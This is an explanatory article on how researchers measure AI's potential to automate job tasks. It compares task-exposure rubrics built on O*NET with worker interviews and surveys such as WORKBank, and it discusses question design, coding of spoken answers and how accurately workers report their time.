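# Workers' accounts of which tasks AI could automate: how interviews elicit them and how they compare with exposure measures

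## What does a task-exposure measure say, and what does it leave out?

Most estimates of how AI could affect employment rest on exposure measures, which score how far an AI system could do, or speed up, the tasks that make up an occupation. Researchers take a published list of tasks and have experts, hired raters or a language model judge each one. Researchers can also ask the people who do the work. An interviewer can ask a payroll clerk which tasks fill the day, how long each takes, which are tedious, and which an AI could or should take over. *Generative AI and Jobs* (Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues, 2025), a study for the United Nations' International Labour Organization (ILO), combined the two approaches. The researchers asked 1,640 people employed in Poland how far generative AI could automate tasks from their own occupational group, then had experts review a large sample of the ratings.

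When a worker's answer and an exposure score disagree, one of them may be wrong, or the two may measure different things. To tell which, one has to know how the score is produced.

### Why economists split jobs into tasks

The economist David Autor defines a task as "a unit of work activity that produces output". His examples, cited in a review of automation forecasts by the research organisation Epoch AI, include moving an object, performing a calculation and resolving a discrepancy. An occupation is a bundle of such tasks, so a technology may automate one without automating the others. Epoch AI points out that technology has transformed the daily work of secretaries and software engineers, but both occupations still exist.

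Estimates of automation risk depend a good deal on whether a study assesses whole occupations or individual tasks. In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne asked AI researchers whether technology could fully automate each of 70 occupations, and extrapolated from the answers to all the others. They put about half of US employment at high risk. Melanie Arntz and co-authors repeated the estimate in 2016 using survey data on workers' tasks, and got 9% across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The comparison is rough because the figures cover different countries, but Epoch AI reports that task-level studies typically found a smaller high-risk share.

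AI automates a task when it does the task in a person's place, and augments it when it helps a person do it. Epoch AI adds deskilling, where a technology lowers the skill a task requires, and finds that much of the literature on measuring automation does not carefully separate these effects.

### Where the task lists come from

Most studies take their tasks from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. Its current release, 31.0, came out in August 2026, according to O*NET's *What's New?* page. It contains 18,838 task statements, and O*NET's *Task Statements* documentation links each to exactly one occupation. Each statement is a short line that opens with a verb, such as "Compute wages and deductions, and enter data into computers," which appears in the list for payroll and timekeeping clerks reprinted by Irvine Valley College. Job holders and occupational experts rate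 the statements for O*NET. A task counts as core if its relevance is at least 67% and its average importance is at least 3 out of 5; the remaining tasks are supplemental.

O*NET also groups tasks under broader "work activities", which are easy to misrate. For example, "executing financial transactions" covers both a casino cashier who cashes cheques over a counter and an online merchant who emails confirmations. Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) use this pair in *GPTs are GPTs* to warn that a single AI rating for the activity would hardly fit both.

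The International Standard Classification of Occupations (ISCO) is designed to let countries compare their employment statistics. ILO's *Resolution Concerning Updating the International Standard Classification of Occupations* (2007) defines a job as the set of tasks and duties that one person does or should do, and an occupation as a set of jobs whose main tasks are highly similar. ISCO sorts occupations by skill level and specialisation into ten major groups, from managers to the armed forces, and then into three finer levels. The current version, ISCO-08, has far fewer task descriptions than O*NET. It must have about 3,000, since Gmyrek and colleagues describe Poland's national list of 29,753 tasks as a tenfold expansion. ISCO's advantage is that it is meant for use across countries, whereas O*NET describes American jobs, and a researcher who applies O*NET elsewhere has to assume that people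 with the same job title do much the same things there.

### The test of halving the time

The rubric that Eloundou and colleagues wrote became the standard exposure measure for large language models (LLMs), the text-producing systems behind chatbots. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI. A rater imagines a worker of average expertise, equipped with a laptop and the usual software, and judges whether an LLM could cut the time for a task by at least half at equal quality. Equal quality means that whoever receives the result would not notice or care that an AI had helped. There are three main labels:

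- **E0, no exposure.** The LLM brings little or no saving of time, or makes the result worse. Tasks that require a high degree of human interaction, such as demonstrations in person, also belong here.
- **E1, direct exposure.** The LLM can halve the time through an ordinary chat window. Drafting, translating and summarising a medium-length document are typical cases.
- **E2, exposure through added software.** The LLM alone falls short, but a rater can easily imagine software on top of it that would halve the time, for instance a tool that searches a company's own records.

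The full rubric also has a label, E3, for tasks that need image capabilities. The authors merge E3 with E2 in their analysis. They call the 50% threshold somewhat arbitrary and chose it because raters find it easy to interpret.

The rubric's labels can be generous. Prescribing medication gets an E2, although a human still has to make the final decision, according to the accompanying note. Negotiating a contract also gets an E2, although many people would first have to accept new tools, according to its note.

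From the labels the authors compute three scores for each occupation. If E1 and E2 stand for the weighted shares of its tasks with those labels, then:

- α (alpha) = E1
- β (beta) = E1 + 0.5 × E2
- ζ (zeta, which also goes by gamma elsewhere) = E1 + E2

Alpha is a lower bound that counts only the chat window. Zeta is an upper bound that also counts the imagined software in full. Beta gives that software half credit because somebody still has to invest in it. With human raters, the average occupation scored 0.14 on alpha, 0.30 on beta and 0.46 on zeta.

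Giving E2 tasks half credit, as beta does, greatly affects how many workers count as exposed. In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) varied that credit while keeping the 2023 ratings fixed, and counted the US workers in occupations that scored above 0.5. They found 5.5 million such workers with no credit, 36.2 million with half credit and 74.1 million with full credit. They argue that how much credit to give depends on what the index is for, and that no data can settle it.

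### A worked score

An invented occupation shows the arithmetic. Suppose that a coordinator at a veterinary clinic spends a 40-hour week on five tasks.

| Task | Label | Task score under beta | Hours a week | Share of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write reminders and follow-up letters to clients | E1 | 1 | 4 | 0.10 |
| Edit the clinic's leaflets on animal care | E1 | 1 | 2 | 0.05 |
| Answer clients' questions from the treatment records | E2 | 0.5 | 8 | 0.20 |
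| Receive clients and animals at the front desk | E0 | 0 | 18 | 0.45 |
| Unpack and shelve medical supplies | E0 | 0 | 8 | 0.20 |

With equal weights, beta is the plain average of the task scores:

(1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0 + 0) / 5 = 0.50

With weights for time, each task score counts in proportion to the hours behind it:

(0.10 × 1) + (0.05 × 1) + (0.20 × 0.5) + (0.45 × 0) + (0.20 × 0) = 0.25

So the score falls by half even though no one's opinion about AI has changed. Mouchel and colleagues use the second method, multiplying each task's score by its estimated share of working time and adding up the results. Eloundou and colleagues have no time shares, and their main scores give core tasks twice the weight of supplemental ones. If the leaflets are the coordinator's only supplemental task, that weighting gives a score of 4/9, or 0.44.

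A colleague with the same title who works mostly in the back office might spend 16 hours on letters, 6 on leaflets, 12 on questions from the records, 4 at the front desk and 2 on supplies. This person's time-weighted beta would be 0.70.

Neither 0.25 nor 0.70 measures the share of the job that will disappear or the share of hours saved. The two E1 tasks take the first coordinator six hours a week, so halving that time would free three hours, or 7.5% of the week. A tool for searching the treatment records could free another four hours, if someone built it and the clinic bought it.

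### A rubric from 2023

Raters in 2023 had to imagine a model that could take in about 2,000 words of text and had no facts from the past year unless the user supplied them. The chat products they had in mind ran on the GPT-3.5 family. Current systems can use browsers and office software to carry out work in many steps, so when Mouchel and colleagues rewrote the rubric for 2026, they described an agentic system, one that plans, searches the web and works in standard office programs with the worker's own access rights. The 2023 rubric included tools for summarising longer documents and looking up current facts among its examples of software that someone might one day build. General chatbots now do both, so tasks rated E2 because they needed those tools would move to E1.

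Some employment studies in 2026 still use the 2023 scores, partly because nobody designed the measurement to be repeated. If a worker today rates a task as easy for AI and the index scores it zero, the reason may be that the index is out of date.

### What the score does not contain

O*NET has one task list per occupation, so an index built on it gives both of the clinic's coordinators the same number, however they spend their weeks. Eloundou and colleagues did part of the rating themselves and gave the rest to people experienced in reviewing the output of OpenAI's models. These reviewers did not come from a wide range of occupations and mostly did not know which occupation an activity belonged to. Eloundou and colleagues concede that high-quality labels would require people who do the jobs or at least know them in depth, which is a fairly strong argument for asking workers.

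Task lists also lag behind the work. O*NET's *Appendix 4. Content Updates Since Release 4.0* records that release 29.3 added drone-related task statements for 55 occupations. Some people in those occupations were presumably flying drones already, but an index based on the older list could not score that work. Release 31.0 added new survey data for 208 of the 912 occupations that have such data, so most still have older ratings.

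Working time is also missing. The scales in O*NET's *Task Ratings* file are importance, relevance and frequency, and frequency is a poor proxy for hours because a task done every day may take two minutes. Mouchel and colleagues estimate time shares from the relevance and frequency answers. This is better than treating all tasks alike, but it is still an inference. The hours in the worked example could only come from watching the coordinator, checking records, or asking.

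Task statements also omit parts of the work. A coordinator about to send a vaccination reminder may remember that the dog died last week, and no task list has an entry for that. Eloundou and colleagues doubt that occupations can be completely broken down into tasks, since competent work may need tacit skills and some tasks can only start once others are finished. They write that if the breakdown misrepresents how people work, their analysis "would largely be invalidated". That may be slightly too harsh, since an incomplete list can still distinguish translators from roofers, but it is weak support for claims about a particular person's week.

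The human raters and GPT-4, which also served as a rater, tended to struggle to rate tasks where a regulation or norm calls for human judgment, and tasks where several people would have to change their habits before AI could help. In *AI and jobs*, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly that exposure measures assess whether AI could do a task but ignore the economic, legal, ethical and social factors that determine how likely and how fast adoption is.

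Finally, the score does not measure whether anyone wants the change or what kind of change it would be. Eloundou and colleagues state that exposure does not distinguish technology that augments labour from technology that displaces it. The clinic's leaflets could be rated E1 whether a coordinator would write them in half the time or the clinic would no longer need anyone to write them. They could also be rated E1 if the coordinator likes writing leaflets more than any other part of the job and does not intend to stop.

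### Four questions that need different evidence

The leaflets raise four questions: whether AI can draft them, whether the coordinator wants it to, whether the clinic will use it anyway, and whether it will still save time once someone has checked the drafts. Answering one does not answer the others.

| Question | Sources that can answer it | Where they fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Could AI do the task? | Graded AI output on the task itself; failing that, ratings by experts, models or workers | Ratings are judgments about a system at one date |
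| Does the worker want it to? | Interviews and surveys of people who do the job | A wish reveals nothing about feasibility |
| Do people use AI for it? | Usage records and adoption surveys | Records cover one provider's users; surveys rely on memory and candour |
| Does it save time? | Trials and field studies that measure the work with and without AI | Results hold for the tasks and tools in the trial |

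Even careful measures can mix AI's capability with its use. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (Steele and Cruz, 2026) describes an index by Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory that draws on records of work-related requests to Anthropic's model Claude. A task scores zero if Claude handles too few such requests or if the task's beta from the 2023 rubric is below 0.5, so the index of use partly depends on an older judgment of capability. People may also use another product for tasks they don't bring to Claude, which the request records would not show.

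The rubric's threshold for an E1 label is halving the time a task takes, which doubles output per hour, a gain of 100%. Measured gains are smaller. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report gains of about 20–60% in controlled trials and 15–30% in field experiments, and over 70% of the experimental studies they reviewed used simple, well-defined tasks. This gap does not prove the E1 labels wrong, because the trials tested models that are now old and not all of them measured output per hour. Eloundou and colleagues set the threshold high partly because they guessed that real savings would be slightly or far below their estimates.

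## What does an interview about task automation ask?

Workers can help answer all four questions, but only if the interviewer keeps them separate. Studies often ask one or two and infer the rest, so the exact wording matters a lot. Several recent studies take their wording from WORKBank, a Stanford database of US workers' ratings that Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Future of Work with AI Agents*. Participants first talk about their job, then answer up to fourteen questions about each of several tasks.

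### The spoken part

The WORKBank survey opens with five open questions. Participants answer aloud and can correct the transcript as it appears. They describe:

1. what they do for work
2. which tasks they typically do, thinking of the time each takes
3. which tools or software they use, sorted by how often
4. how they go about each of the three tasks that take longest
5. how they envision using AI in their daily work

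The interview is meant to get people thinking about their actual work before they rate anything, and speaking is quicker than typing. Ordering tasks by how long they take should bring up long, dull ones that people might otherwise skip, although people often misjudge where their time goes. The interview covers tools because any saving from AI depends on what the worker already uses.

The walk-through reveals steps that aren't apparent from a job title. One art director described collecting research in a note-taking program, rewriting it as a more formal Word document, exporting a PDF, and then passing sketches back and forth between artists on Discord and colleagues who gave feedback. AI could probably help with some of those steps much more than others.

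The AI question comes last, so people describe their work before anyone brings up automation. But it also comes just before the ratings, so someone who has spoken out against AI may rate tasks to match. The wording, "How do you envision using AI in your daily work?", implies that the person will use it. Some participants rejected that premise, and others may have gone along with it out of politeness.

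A bigger limitation is that participants rate O*NET's task statements rather than the tasks they have just described. The art director said that internal meetings take up a lot of time, but could rate meetings only if O*NET had a suitable statement and the survey happened to show it. Shao and colleagues suggest searching the transcripts for emerging tasks that O*NET misses.

### Fourteen questions about each task

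Participants first say whether they have done a task before. Those who haven't skip the remaining questions about it, which keeps out pure speculation. The others rate themselves as novice, average or expert, say how closely the task relates to their core skills, and choose the share of their daily work it takes: 10, 30, 50, 70 or 100%. The lowest option is 48 minutes of an eight-hour day, so participants have to round up shorter tasks.

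Workers pass this check if they have done the task even once. Ghia, Ranjit and colleagues (2026) used a stricter check in *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?*, which reuses two of WORKBank's questions. They kept only tasks that at least three participants called highly familiar, which left 202 workers, 171 tasks and 620 ratings.

Next, WORKBank participants rate how worried they would be about losing their job if AI could do the task completely, and how much they enjoy the task, leaving salary aside. They then rate how much they would want AI to do it. Shao and colleagues chose this order so that people would weigh both considerations first. It may produce more considered answers, but it may also lower the stated desire for automation by bringing up job loss just beforehand. Everyone got the questions in the same order, so the data cannot separate the two effects. Asking a random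 half of participants about desire first would make that possible. Ghia and colleagues randomised the order of the tasks, which spreads out fatigue but does not address the effect of question order.

Participants who rate their desire to have a task automated at 3 or more out of 5 then see a list of reasons for automating it, for instance that it is tedious or stressful. Those who choose 1 or 2 see no list of reasons against, so their objections can only come from the spoken interview, which takes place before they see any of the tasks. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked more about possible objections in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, a survey of 289 US adults about AI agents at work and in everyday life. Their questions covered privacy and whether automation would make an activity less fulfilling.

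In the last group of WORKBank questions, participants rate how much the task involves physical action, uncertainty or high stakes, specific expertise, and interpersonal communication or empathy. They then say how much AI would need to collaborate with them to complete the task effectively. The answers correspond to the Human Agency Scale, which runs from H1, where AI handles the task alone, to H5, where it cannot function without continuous human involvement. The first four questions all raise reasons to keep a person involved, and none asks whether the task follows fixed rules or whether mistakes would be easy to spot. This probably pushes answers towards the human end of the scale.

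Questions about demographics, AI use and general attitudes to AI come at the very end, so they cannot influence the ratings. Shao and colleagues use the attitudes to predict how much people want automation, but some of that relationship may arise because giving the ratings first influenced the attitudes people reported.

### Who took part in WORKBank

Shao and colleagues collected their data from January to May 2025. Of the 1,678 participants, 1,060 came through the paid-study platform Prolific, 184 through the freelance marketplace Upwork, and 434 through LinkedIn and flyers. Those from Prolific had to be employed US nationals who were fluent in English and used a computer or mobile device for at least a quarter of their work. Participants gave 7,016 task ratings, about four each.

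Before showing anyone the tasks, the researchers cut O*NET's list from 18,796 statements to 2,131. They had the language model GPT-4o judge whether each occupation mainly involves computers and whether each task could be done on one, and they dropped tasks that people do less than monthly. The invented clinic coordinator's front-desk work and shelving would presumably fail this filter, although they take up 26 of the 40 hours.

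Finally, the researchers kept only occupations with at least ten participants, which left 1,500 people, 104 occupations and 844 tasks. The minimum applies to occupations, not tasks, so the average for a single task can rest on fewer than ten people. Some published averages, such as 4.67 and 1.67, could come from three raters.

The sample broadly resembles the US workforce by sector but is somewhat younger than the workforce in the same occupations. To protect privacy, Shao and colleagues did not link recruitment source to the ratings, so they cannot break down the final sample of 1,500 by source.

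### A working day, then an imagined AI

A longer interview can cover more than a list of tasks. For *AI in the Workplace*, Ghosh, Hassenzahl and Sadeghian (2026) interviewed 24 people for an hour each in early 2024, with eight each from IT, restaurant and bar jobs, and healthcare. Participants described a typical working day, the technology they used, and what they found satisfying and dissatisfying. They also answered questions about the decency of their job, such as its hours, pay and security, and about its meaningfulness, including autonomy and recognition. The interviewer then asked them to imagine working with an AI of their choice and went through the same topics again.

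Asking workers to describe a typical day gives every prediction a baseline from the same person. If a waiter expects long hours in a future with AI, the researcher can check whether the waiter already works long hours. But people describing a "typical" day may play down interruptions and leave out work that comes up once a month.

Ghosh and colleagues deliberately let people choose what kind of AI to imagine, which makes the answers hard to compare. IT workers mostly pictured assistants that would summarise meetings or suggest code, whereas several restaurant workers pictured robots or androids. All eight IT workers already used tools such as ChatGPT or GitHub Copilot in their everyday work, and two of the restaurant workers had tried ChatGPT out of curiosity. When the groups disagree about what AI would do to their jobs, they are partly talking about different technologies. The researchers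 accept this as a limitation.

Between November 2021 and March 2022, the non-profit Partnership on AI studied customer service agents in India, data annotators in sub-Saharan Africa and warehouse workers in the United States. All of them already worked with AI that they could observe directly. Participants first responded to diary prompts in text, voice or video, and some then took part in a 60-minute interview. The interviewer asked everyone some common questions and added others about each person's diary entries. WORKBank's five fixed questions don't allow that kind of follow-up. However, diaries take more effort from participants and would be expensive to run with 1,500 people.

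The project was also careful about who would see the answers, which matters when a frank answer might suggest that the worker's job could be cut. At the African site, the employer made the introductions. According to its methods appendix, Partnership on AI had invitations sent to personal email addresses, and participants used their own devices outside working hours. The employer agreed in writing to receive only general themes. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that some of their own participants may have held back because they worried about job security or surveillance.

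### Three truthful answers about one task

Studies differ most in how they ask about automation. In *Inferring Work Task Automatability from AI Expert Evidence*, Duckworth, Graham and Osborne (2019) asked 156 AI experts whether "technology exists today that could automate these tasks". The answer options ran from "not automatable today" to "completely automatable today", plus "unsure". The Polish survey by Gmyrek and colleagues asked workers a similar question about generative AI. WORKBank instead asks workers to suppose that AI can do the task completely, and then asks how much they want it to. The test in the exposure rubric by Eloundou and colleagues is whether a language model could halve the time a task takes at equal quality.

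Another invented worker, a payroll clerk at a building firm, has the O*NET task "Compute wages and deductions, and enter data into computers." The clerk spends six hours a month on it. The firm's payroll program already does the calculations, and the clerk spends four of the six hours phoning site managers about hours missing from the time sheets.

| Question | Truthful answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
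| Could technology that exists today automate this? | Completely | Clocking-in systems can send hours straight to payroll, though the firm has not bought one |
| If AI could do it completely, how much would you want it to? | Slightly | The clerk likes the phone calls, which are the main contact with people on the sites |
| Would a language model halve the time it takes? | No | It could save at most the two hours spent at the computer, a third of the total |

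The clerk's three answers don't contradict each other, because each concerns a different technology. A researcher with only the answer about any technology on the market would record the task as fully automatable. One with only the answer about an imagined AI that works perfectly would record that the clerk barely wants the task automated, and one with only the answer about a language model added to the way the firm works now would record the task as unexposed.

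*The impact of AI on the workplace* (Milanez, 2023) reports OECD case studies of firms that had already introduced AI, and its interviews avoid hypotheticals altogether. The guide for worker interviews includes 24 questions, among them whether the technology has added any tasks and whether there are tasks the worker no longer does. The answers are easier to check against events, but they cover only AI that an employer has chosen to install. The interviews date from 2021 and 2022, before chatbots such as ChatGPT were common in offices.

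Even the desire question can be read in two ways. WORKBank's answers run from "not at all" through "slightly", "moderately" and "a lot" to "entirely". "Moderately" could mean a mild wish to hand over the whole task or a strong wish to hand over half of it. *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (2026) defines "moderately" as about half the task in prompts that ask a language model to answer as a worker. People who answered the version without this definition may have had either meaning in mind, so an average of 3 is hard to interpret.

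### Collaboration needed or collaboration wanted?

WORKBank has a similar but more serious problem with its question about collaboration. Participants are asked "how much of your collaboration would be needed to complete this task effectively?", and Shao and colleagues report the answer as the level of human agency that workers desire. But workers may want to be more or less involved in a task than they think AI needs them to be.

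Later researchers have interpreted the same scale in two ways. *From Tool to Agent* (2026) describes it as a measure of preferred involvement, and *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) treats the answers as showing how much involvement workers want to keep. Ghia and colleagues instead take the answers as a sign of whether automation seems feasible.

Their reading is closer to the on-screen wording. WORKBank's follow-up question also supports it, since six of its seven possible reasons for collaboration describe the task, such as its need for physical action or specific knowledge. Only one describes something the worker wants, which is control over high-stakes decisions. Shao and colleagues found that workers generally prefer more human agency than experts consider necessary. This may therefore partly mean that workers have less faith in AI than experts do.

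Asking two separate questions would fix this. Wheeler and colleagues do roughly that by measuring how much human collaboration people think an activity requires and how far they would want AI to take the lead.

### How speech becomes data

Spoken answers go through several steps before anyone can count them, and information can be lost at each step, starting with transcription. One art director in WORKBank starts the day by "looking through all the tasks in the sauna", which must be Asana, a project-management program the director mentions later. The director would also accept some help from AI with the "calling process". This is almost certainly culling, or choosing which pictures to keep, which the director had described a little earlier. The second error affects the only task for which the director might welcome AI. Participants could correct their transcripts, but they evidently missed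 some errors.

Researchers next look for themes in the answers. They can sort the answers into categories fixed in advance (deductive coding) or develop the categories from the answers (inductive coding). Partnership on AI used deductive coding for the types of AI product and inductive coding for workers' experiences.

Shao and colleagues used a language model, Claude 3 Opus, to pick out the quotations relevant to a given prompt, summarise them and group the summaries. The researchers then inspected the groups and merged any that overlapped. This check won't recover a remark that the model discarded at the start.

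The prompt also matters. According to the project's website, Stanford SALT Lab's *Future of Work with AI Agents*, the prompt for one analysis concerned workers' "top most common fears" about automation. This is a reasonable way to collect fears, but it doesn't show how prominent they were in the whole conversation. The website lists lack of trust at 45%. According to the paper, this is 45% of the 28% who voiced a concern or negative view, or about one participant in eight.

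Readers who see only a summary can also get the majority view wrong. In the interviews by Ghosh and colleagues, six of the eight restaurant workers expected AI to make no difference to their working hours. One of the other two expected longer hours, and the other feared that shorter hours would mean lower pay. In the summary, service workers nevertheless expect their hours to get worse, because the researchers counted a split between "no change" and "decline" as a decline. They argue that any expected decline points to a risk, and this is a defensible way to flag risks.

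Milanez's material went through an extra stage, in which research teams in eight countries wrote summaries of their case studies. The themes come from coding those summaries and the teams' overall reports, so they could not include details that the teams had left out.

To compare interviews with exposure measures, a coder also has to match what people said to standard tasks. The coder must decide, for example, whether to count the art director's meetings as a separate task or as part of the projects they concern, and the choice changes how much time each task appears to take. WORKBank avoids this step by having people rate O*NET's statements directly, but this leaves out tasks they had just described.

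Grouping tasks loses still more detail. In O*NET's hierarchy, compiling financial data for quarterly budget reports falls under "Documenting/Recording Information". *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* groups WORKBank's tasks at this level and calculates the share in each group with a desire score of at least 3.5, so a task that scores 3.4 counts the same as one that everybody wants to keep.

### A model protocol

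The following protocol combines these designs, with changes to address the problems above. It is untested as a whole. Before starting, the interviewer explains who will see the answers and describes the same AI system to every worker, such as one that can use office software and the web but cannot handle objects. The interviewer repeats questions 7 to 15 for about four tasks, taken in random order. At least two of the tasks come from the worker's own account.

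| | Question | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What is your job, and what are you responsible for? | Identifies the occupation without relying on the job title |
| 2 | Can you take me through your last full working day? | Brings up interruptions and small tasks that a "typical" day may leave out |
| 3 | Which tasks took most of your time last week, and what do you do only monthly or seasonally? | Gives rough time weights and catches rare tasks |
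| 4 | Which tools did you use for them, including any AI? | Sets the baseline for time savings and records current use |
| 5 | How do you do the three longest tasks, step by step? | Shows where the worker waits, checks or asks someone |
| 6 | Which of these O*NET statements fit your work, and what is missing? | Lets the worker do the matching and records the gaps |
| 7 | When did you last do this task, and how often do you do it? | Tests familiarity more strictly than "have you ever" |
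| 8 | Could the AI system I described do this task today: completely, mostly, partly, not at all, or don't you know? | Measures perceived automation potential |
| 9 | Have you seen AI do this task, and how did it go? | Separates experience from hearsay |
| 10 | With your present tools and way of working, would AI at least halve the time, including checking? | Allows comparison with exposure scores |
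| 11 | If AI could do the whole task well, how strongly would you want it to? | Measures desire as a strength of feeling |
| 12 | How much of the task would you want to keep for yourself? | Measures the share a worker wants to retain |
| 13 | How much human involvement would the task need to turn out well? | Keeps need apart from preference |
| 14 | What speaks for handing this task to AI, and what speaks against it? | Collects reasons on both sides from everyone |
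| 15 | How much do you enjoy this task, and would you worry about your job if AI did it? | Helps explain the answers on desire; a random half of participants get it before question 11, to test the effect of order |

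## How well can workers say where their time goes?

Weighting tasks by hours lowered the invented clinic coordinator's exposure score from 0.50 to 0.25. The example assumed those hours, but a real coordinator would have to report them, and most people don't keep count. Researchers have checked reported hours against diaries and cameras, but mostly for broad activities like paid work or housework. There is much less evidence on single tasks within a job.

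### Five ways to ask

- **A share of the usual day.** WORKBank participants choose a percentage for each task. This takes seconds, but the person has to average over many different days.
- **Hours a week.** People estimate a weekly figure for each activity, which is easier to picture than a percentage.
- **Yesterday, rebuilt.** Daniel Kahneman and co-authors introduced the Day Reconstruction Method in *A survey method for characterizing daily life experience* (2004). Participants divide the previous day into episodes, like scenes in a film, and note when each began and ended. Only then do they answer questions about each episode. According to *As cold as a fish?*, a personality study that used the method, participants know that nobody else will see these notes.
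- **A diary.** People record the day as it goes along. The standard European diary has ten-minute slots for a main activity and anything else going on at the same time. It takes about 20 minutes to fill in.
- **Prompts at random moments.** In *Evidence That a Psychopathology Interactome Has Diagnostic Value, Predicting Clinical Needs*, a mental health study, a watch beeped at a random moment in each of ten 90-minute blocks a day for six days. Participants had 15 minutes to write down what they were doing.

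Surveys can also avoid asking for amounts of time. For *Database with country-specific automation risk assessments for occupations*, Somers and Fouarge (2019) asked 964 managers, firm owners and personnel staff in eight European countries whether workers would spend less, the same or more time on each task over the next five years, or stop doing it. The survey took eight minutes on average. The answers show the expected direction of change, but they don't provide weights for an exposure score.

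### How far off are the answers?

People modestly overstate their total working hours. *The overestimated workweek revisited* (Robinson, Martin and colleagues, 2011) compared estimates with diaries in the United States and Belgium and found the estimates 5–10% higher, or two to four extra hours on a 40-hour diary week. Most of the excess came from people who claimed long weeks. Managers may therefore overstate their hours more than service workers do. In *Occupational Differences in Estimates of Time at Work* (Robinson and Gershuny, 2012), people in managerial and farm jobs estimated more than 45 hours a week, and those in food, health and other service jobs estimated fewer than 38.

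In *Measuring time at work*, Jacobs (1998) is more favourable to self-reports, finding that answers to the standard question about weekly hours correlate well with another measure of work time. But a good correlation doesn't rule out a shared bias, because if everyone overstated their hours by 10%, their answers would still correlate perfectly with their actual hours.

Housework may be a better guide than paid work to how people report time spent on tasks. *Measuring the complexity of hours at work* (2002) cites overestimates of 10–15% for paid work and up to 50% for housework. Paid work usually has a starting time and a contract, while housework comes in scattered pieces, as do many tasks within a job, such as answering clients' questions. This is only an analogy, but I would expect larger errors for tasks than for the whole week.

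Gershuny suggests a reason for such errors other than poor memory. In *Remarks Time Use Diary Event*, he argues that people who don't know the answer tend to invent one that shows their day in a good light. Workers might therefore overstate the hours they spend on skilled tasks and understate the hours they spend filing.

Diaries are more accurate, at least for averages. Harms, Gershuny and colleagues (2019), in *A validation study of the Eurostat harmonised European time use study (HETUS)*, had 131 people in Oxfordshire keep a diary for a day while wearing a camera that took a picture every 20 to 30 seconds. Average times in the two records differed by less than 10% for eight of ten activities, including paid work. Individual diaries were less accurate, with significant differences in four of the ten activities. The records matched worst on eating, with 54 minutes in one and 72 in the other,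 because people often eat while doing something else. The same problem arises when someone answers email during a meeting.

Diaries also miss many changes of activity. In a pilot with 14 people, Kelly, Thomas and colleagues (*Developing a Method to Test the Validity of 24 Hour Time Use*, 2015) counted 19.2 activities a day in the diaries and 41.1 when participants went through their pictures with an interviewer. Total times did not differ significantly, but a moderate difference could go undetected in such a small sample.

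The Day Reconstruction Method is coarser still. In the original study, 909 employed women reported 14.1 episodes a day, averaging 61 minutes, according to innovations-report's *New method measures emotional quality of daily experience*. Their reports closely matched established results from random prompts. This supports using the method to study patterns across a group, but doesn't show how accurately any one woman timed her day. *Enabling Older Adults to Provide High-quality Activity Labels* notes that reconstructing the day is less of a burden than answering prompts, but people can still misremember.

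Random prompts largely avoid the memory problem but introduce sampling error. On the beeper schedule above, about 27 prompts would fall within five eight-hour working days. A task that takes a tenth of the time would come up about three times, but could easily come up once or five times by chance. This many prompts per person is enough to estimate an average over many payroll clerks, but gives a poor estimate for any particular clerk.

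### A day that adds up to 150%

For WORKBank, Shao and colleagues ask workers about the share of time they spend on each task, with options of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 100%. They ask about each task separately, so the answers don't have to add up to 100%. For example, a worker could choose 50% for each of four tasks, which would total 16 hours in an eight-hour day.

Suppose the clinic coordinator answers this question for all five tasks. Leaflets take 5% of the time, so the nearest option is 10%. The records and the supplies take 20% each, halfway between two options, and the coordinator rounds both up. The front desk takes 45%, but clients ask many of their questions there. The coordinator counts that time again, gets about 65% and chooses 70%.

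| Task | True share | Answer | Rescaled, all five tasks | Rescaled, computer tasks only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | 10% | 10% | 6.7% | 20% |
| Leaflets | 5% | 10% | 6.7% | 20% |
| Questions from records | 20% | 30% | 20% | 60% |
| Front desk | 45% | 70% | 46.7% | left out |
| Supplies | 20% | 30% | 20% | left out |
| **Total** | **100%** | **150%** | **100%** | **100%** |
| **Letters and leaflets together** | **15%** | **20%** | **13.3%** | **40%** |

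Letters and leaflets, the two directly exposed tasks, actually take six hours a week. The raw answers imply eight hours, and dividing every answer by 1.5 gives 5 hours 20 minutes, which is closer to the actual figure.

But WORKBank would probably filter out the front desk and the shelving, and the other three answers add up to 50%. A researcher who rescales them to 100% puts letters and leaflets at 40% of the job, or 16 hours a week. If the coordinator had rounded the records down to 10%, the figure would be 67%. Rescaling can produce large errors when the list leaves out part of the job, though it works tolerably when the list is complete.

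Coarse options also make it hard for people with one dominant task to answer accurately. Among 98 service workers in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026), the main task took an average of 67% of work time, and 38% of the workers put it at 80% or more. On WORKBank's scale, someone whose main task takes 85% of their time has to choose between 70% and 100%.

A better question would start with the hours the person worked last week and ask them to divide that total among the tasks, with a line for everything else. The answers then have to add up, although people can still divide the total wrongly.

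### Estimating hours without asking for them

Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Time Spent on Work Tasks*, estimate time shares for nearly 18,000 O*NET tasks in 876 occupations. They treat the time a task takes per day as its frequency multiplied by its length on a single occasion:

1. **Frequency.** They convert workers' answers in O*NET's surveys into times per day. "Hourly or more" becomes seven, "several times daily" becomes two, and rarer tasks become fractions.
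2. **Order of length.** The language model GPT-5.2 compares pairs of tasks and picks the one that takes longer on a single occasion. The researchers discard uncertain answers and turn the rest into a ranking.
3. **Fit.** An optimisation program searches for lengths that respect the ranking and fill a seven-hour day. The eighth hour is for breaks and for work that O*NET doesn't list.

They first asked the model for lengths directly, but its answers, like the coordinator's, implied more hours than people work.

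Ranking tasks by duration doesn't determine how long each one takes. For example, a hypothetical clerk handles seven calls and writes one report in a seven-hour day, and the report takes longer than a call. The calls could last 30 minutes each and the report three and a half hours, or the calls 50 minutes each and the report 70 minutes. Among the possible solutions, the researchers choose the one with the largest gap between the longest and shortest task, and they require a minimum gap between neighbours in the ranking. For 64% of occupations, they had to drop part of the ranking to find any solution.

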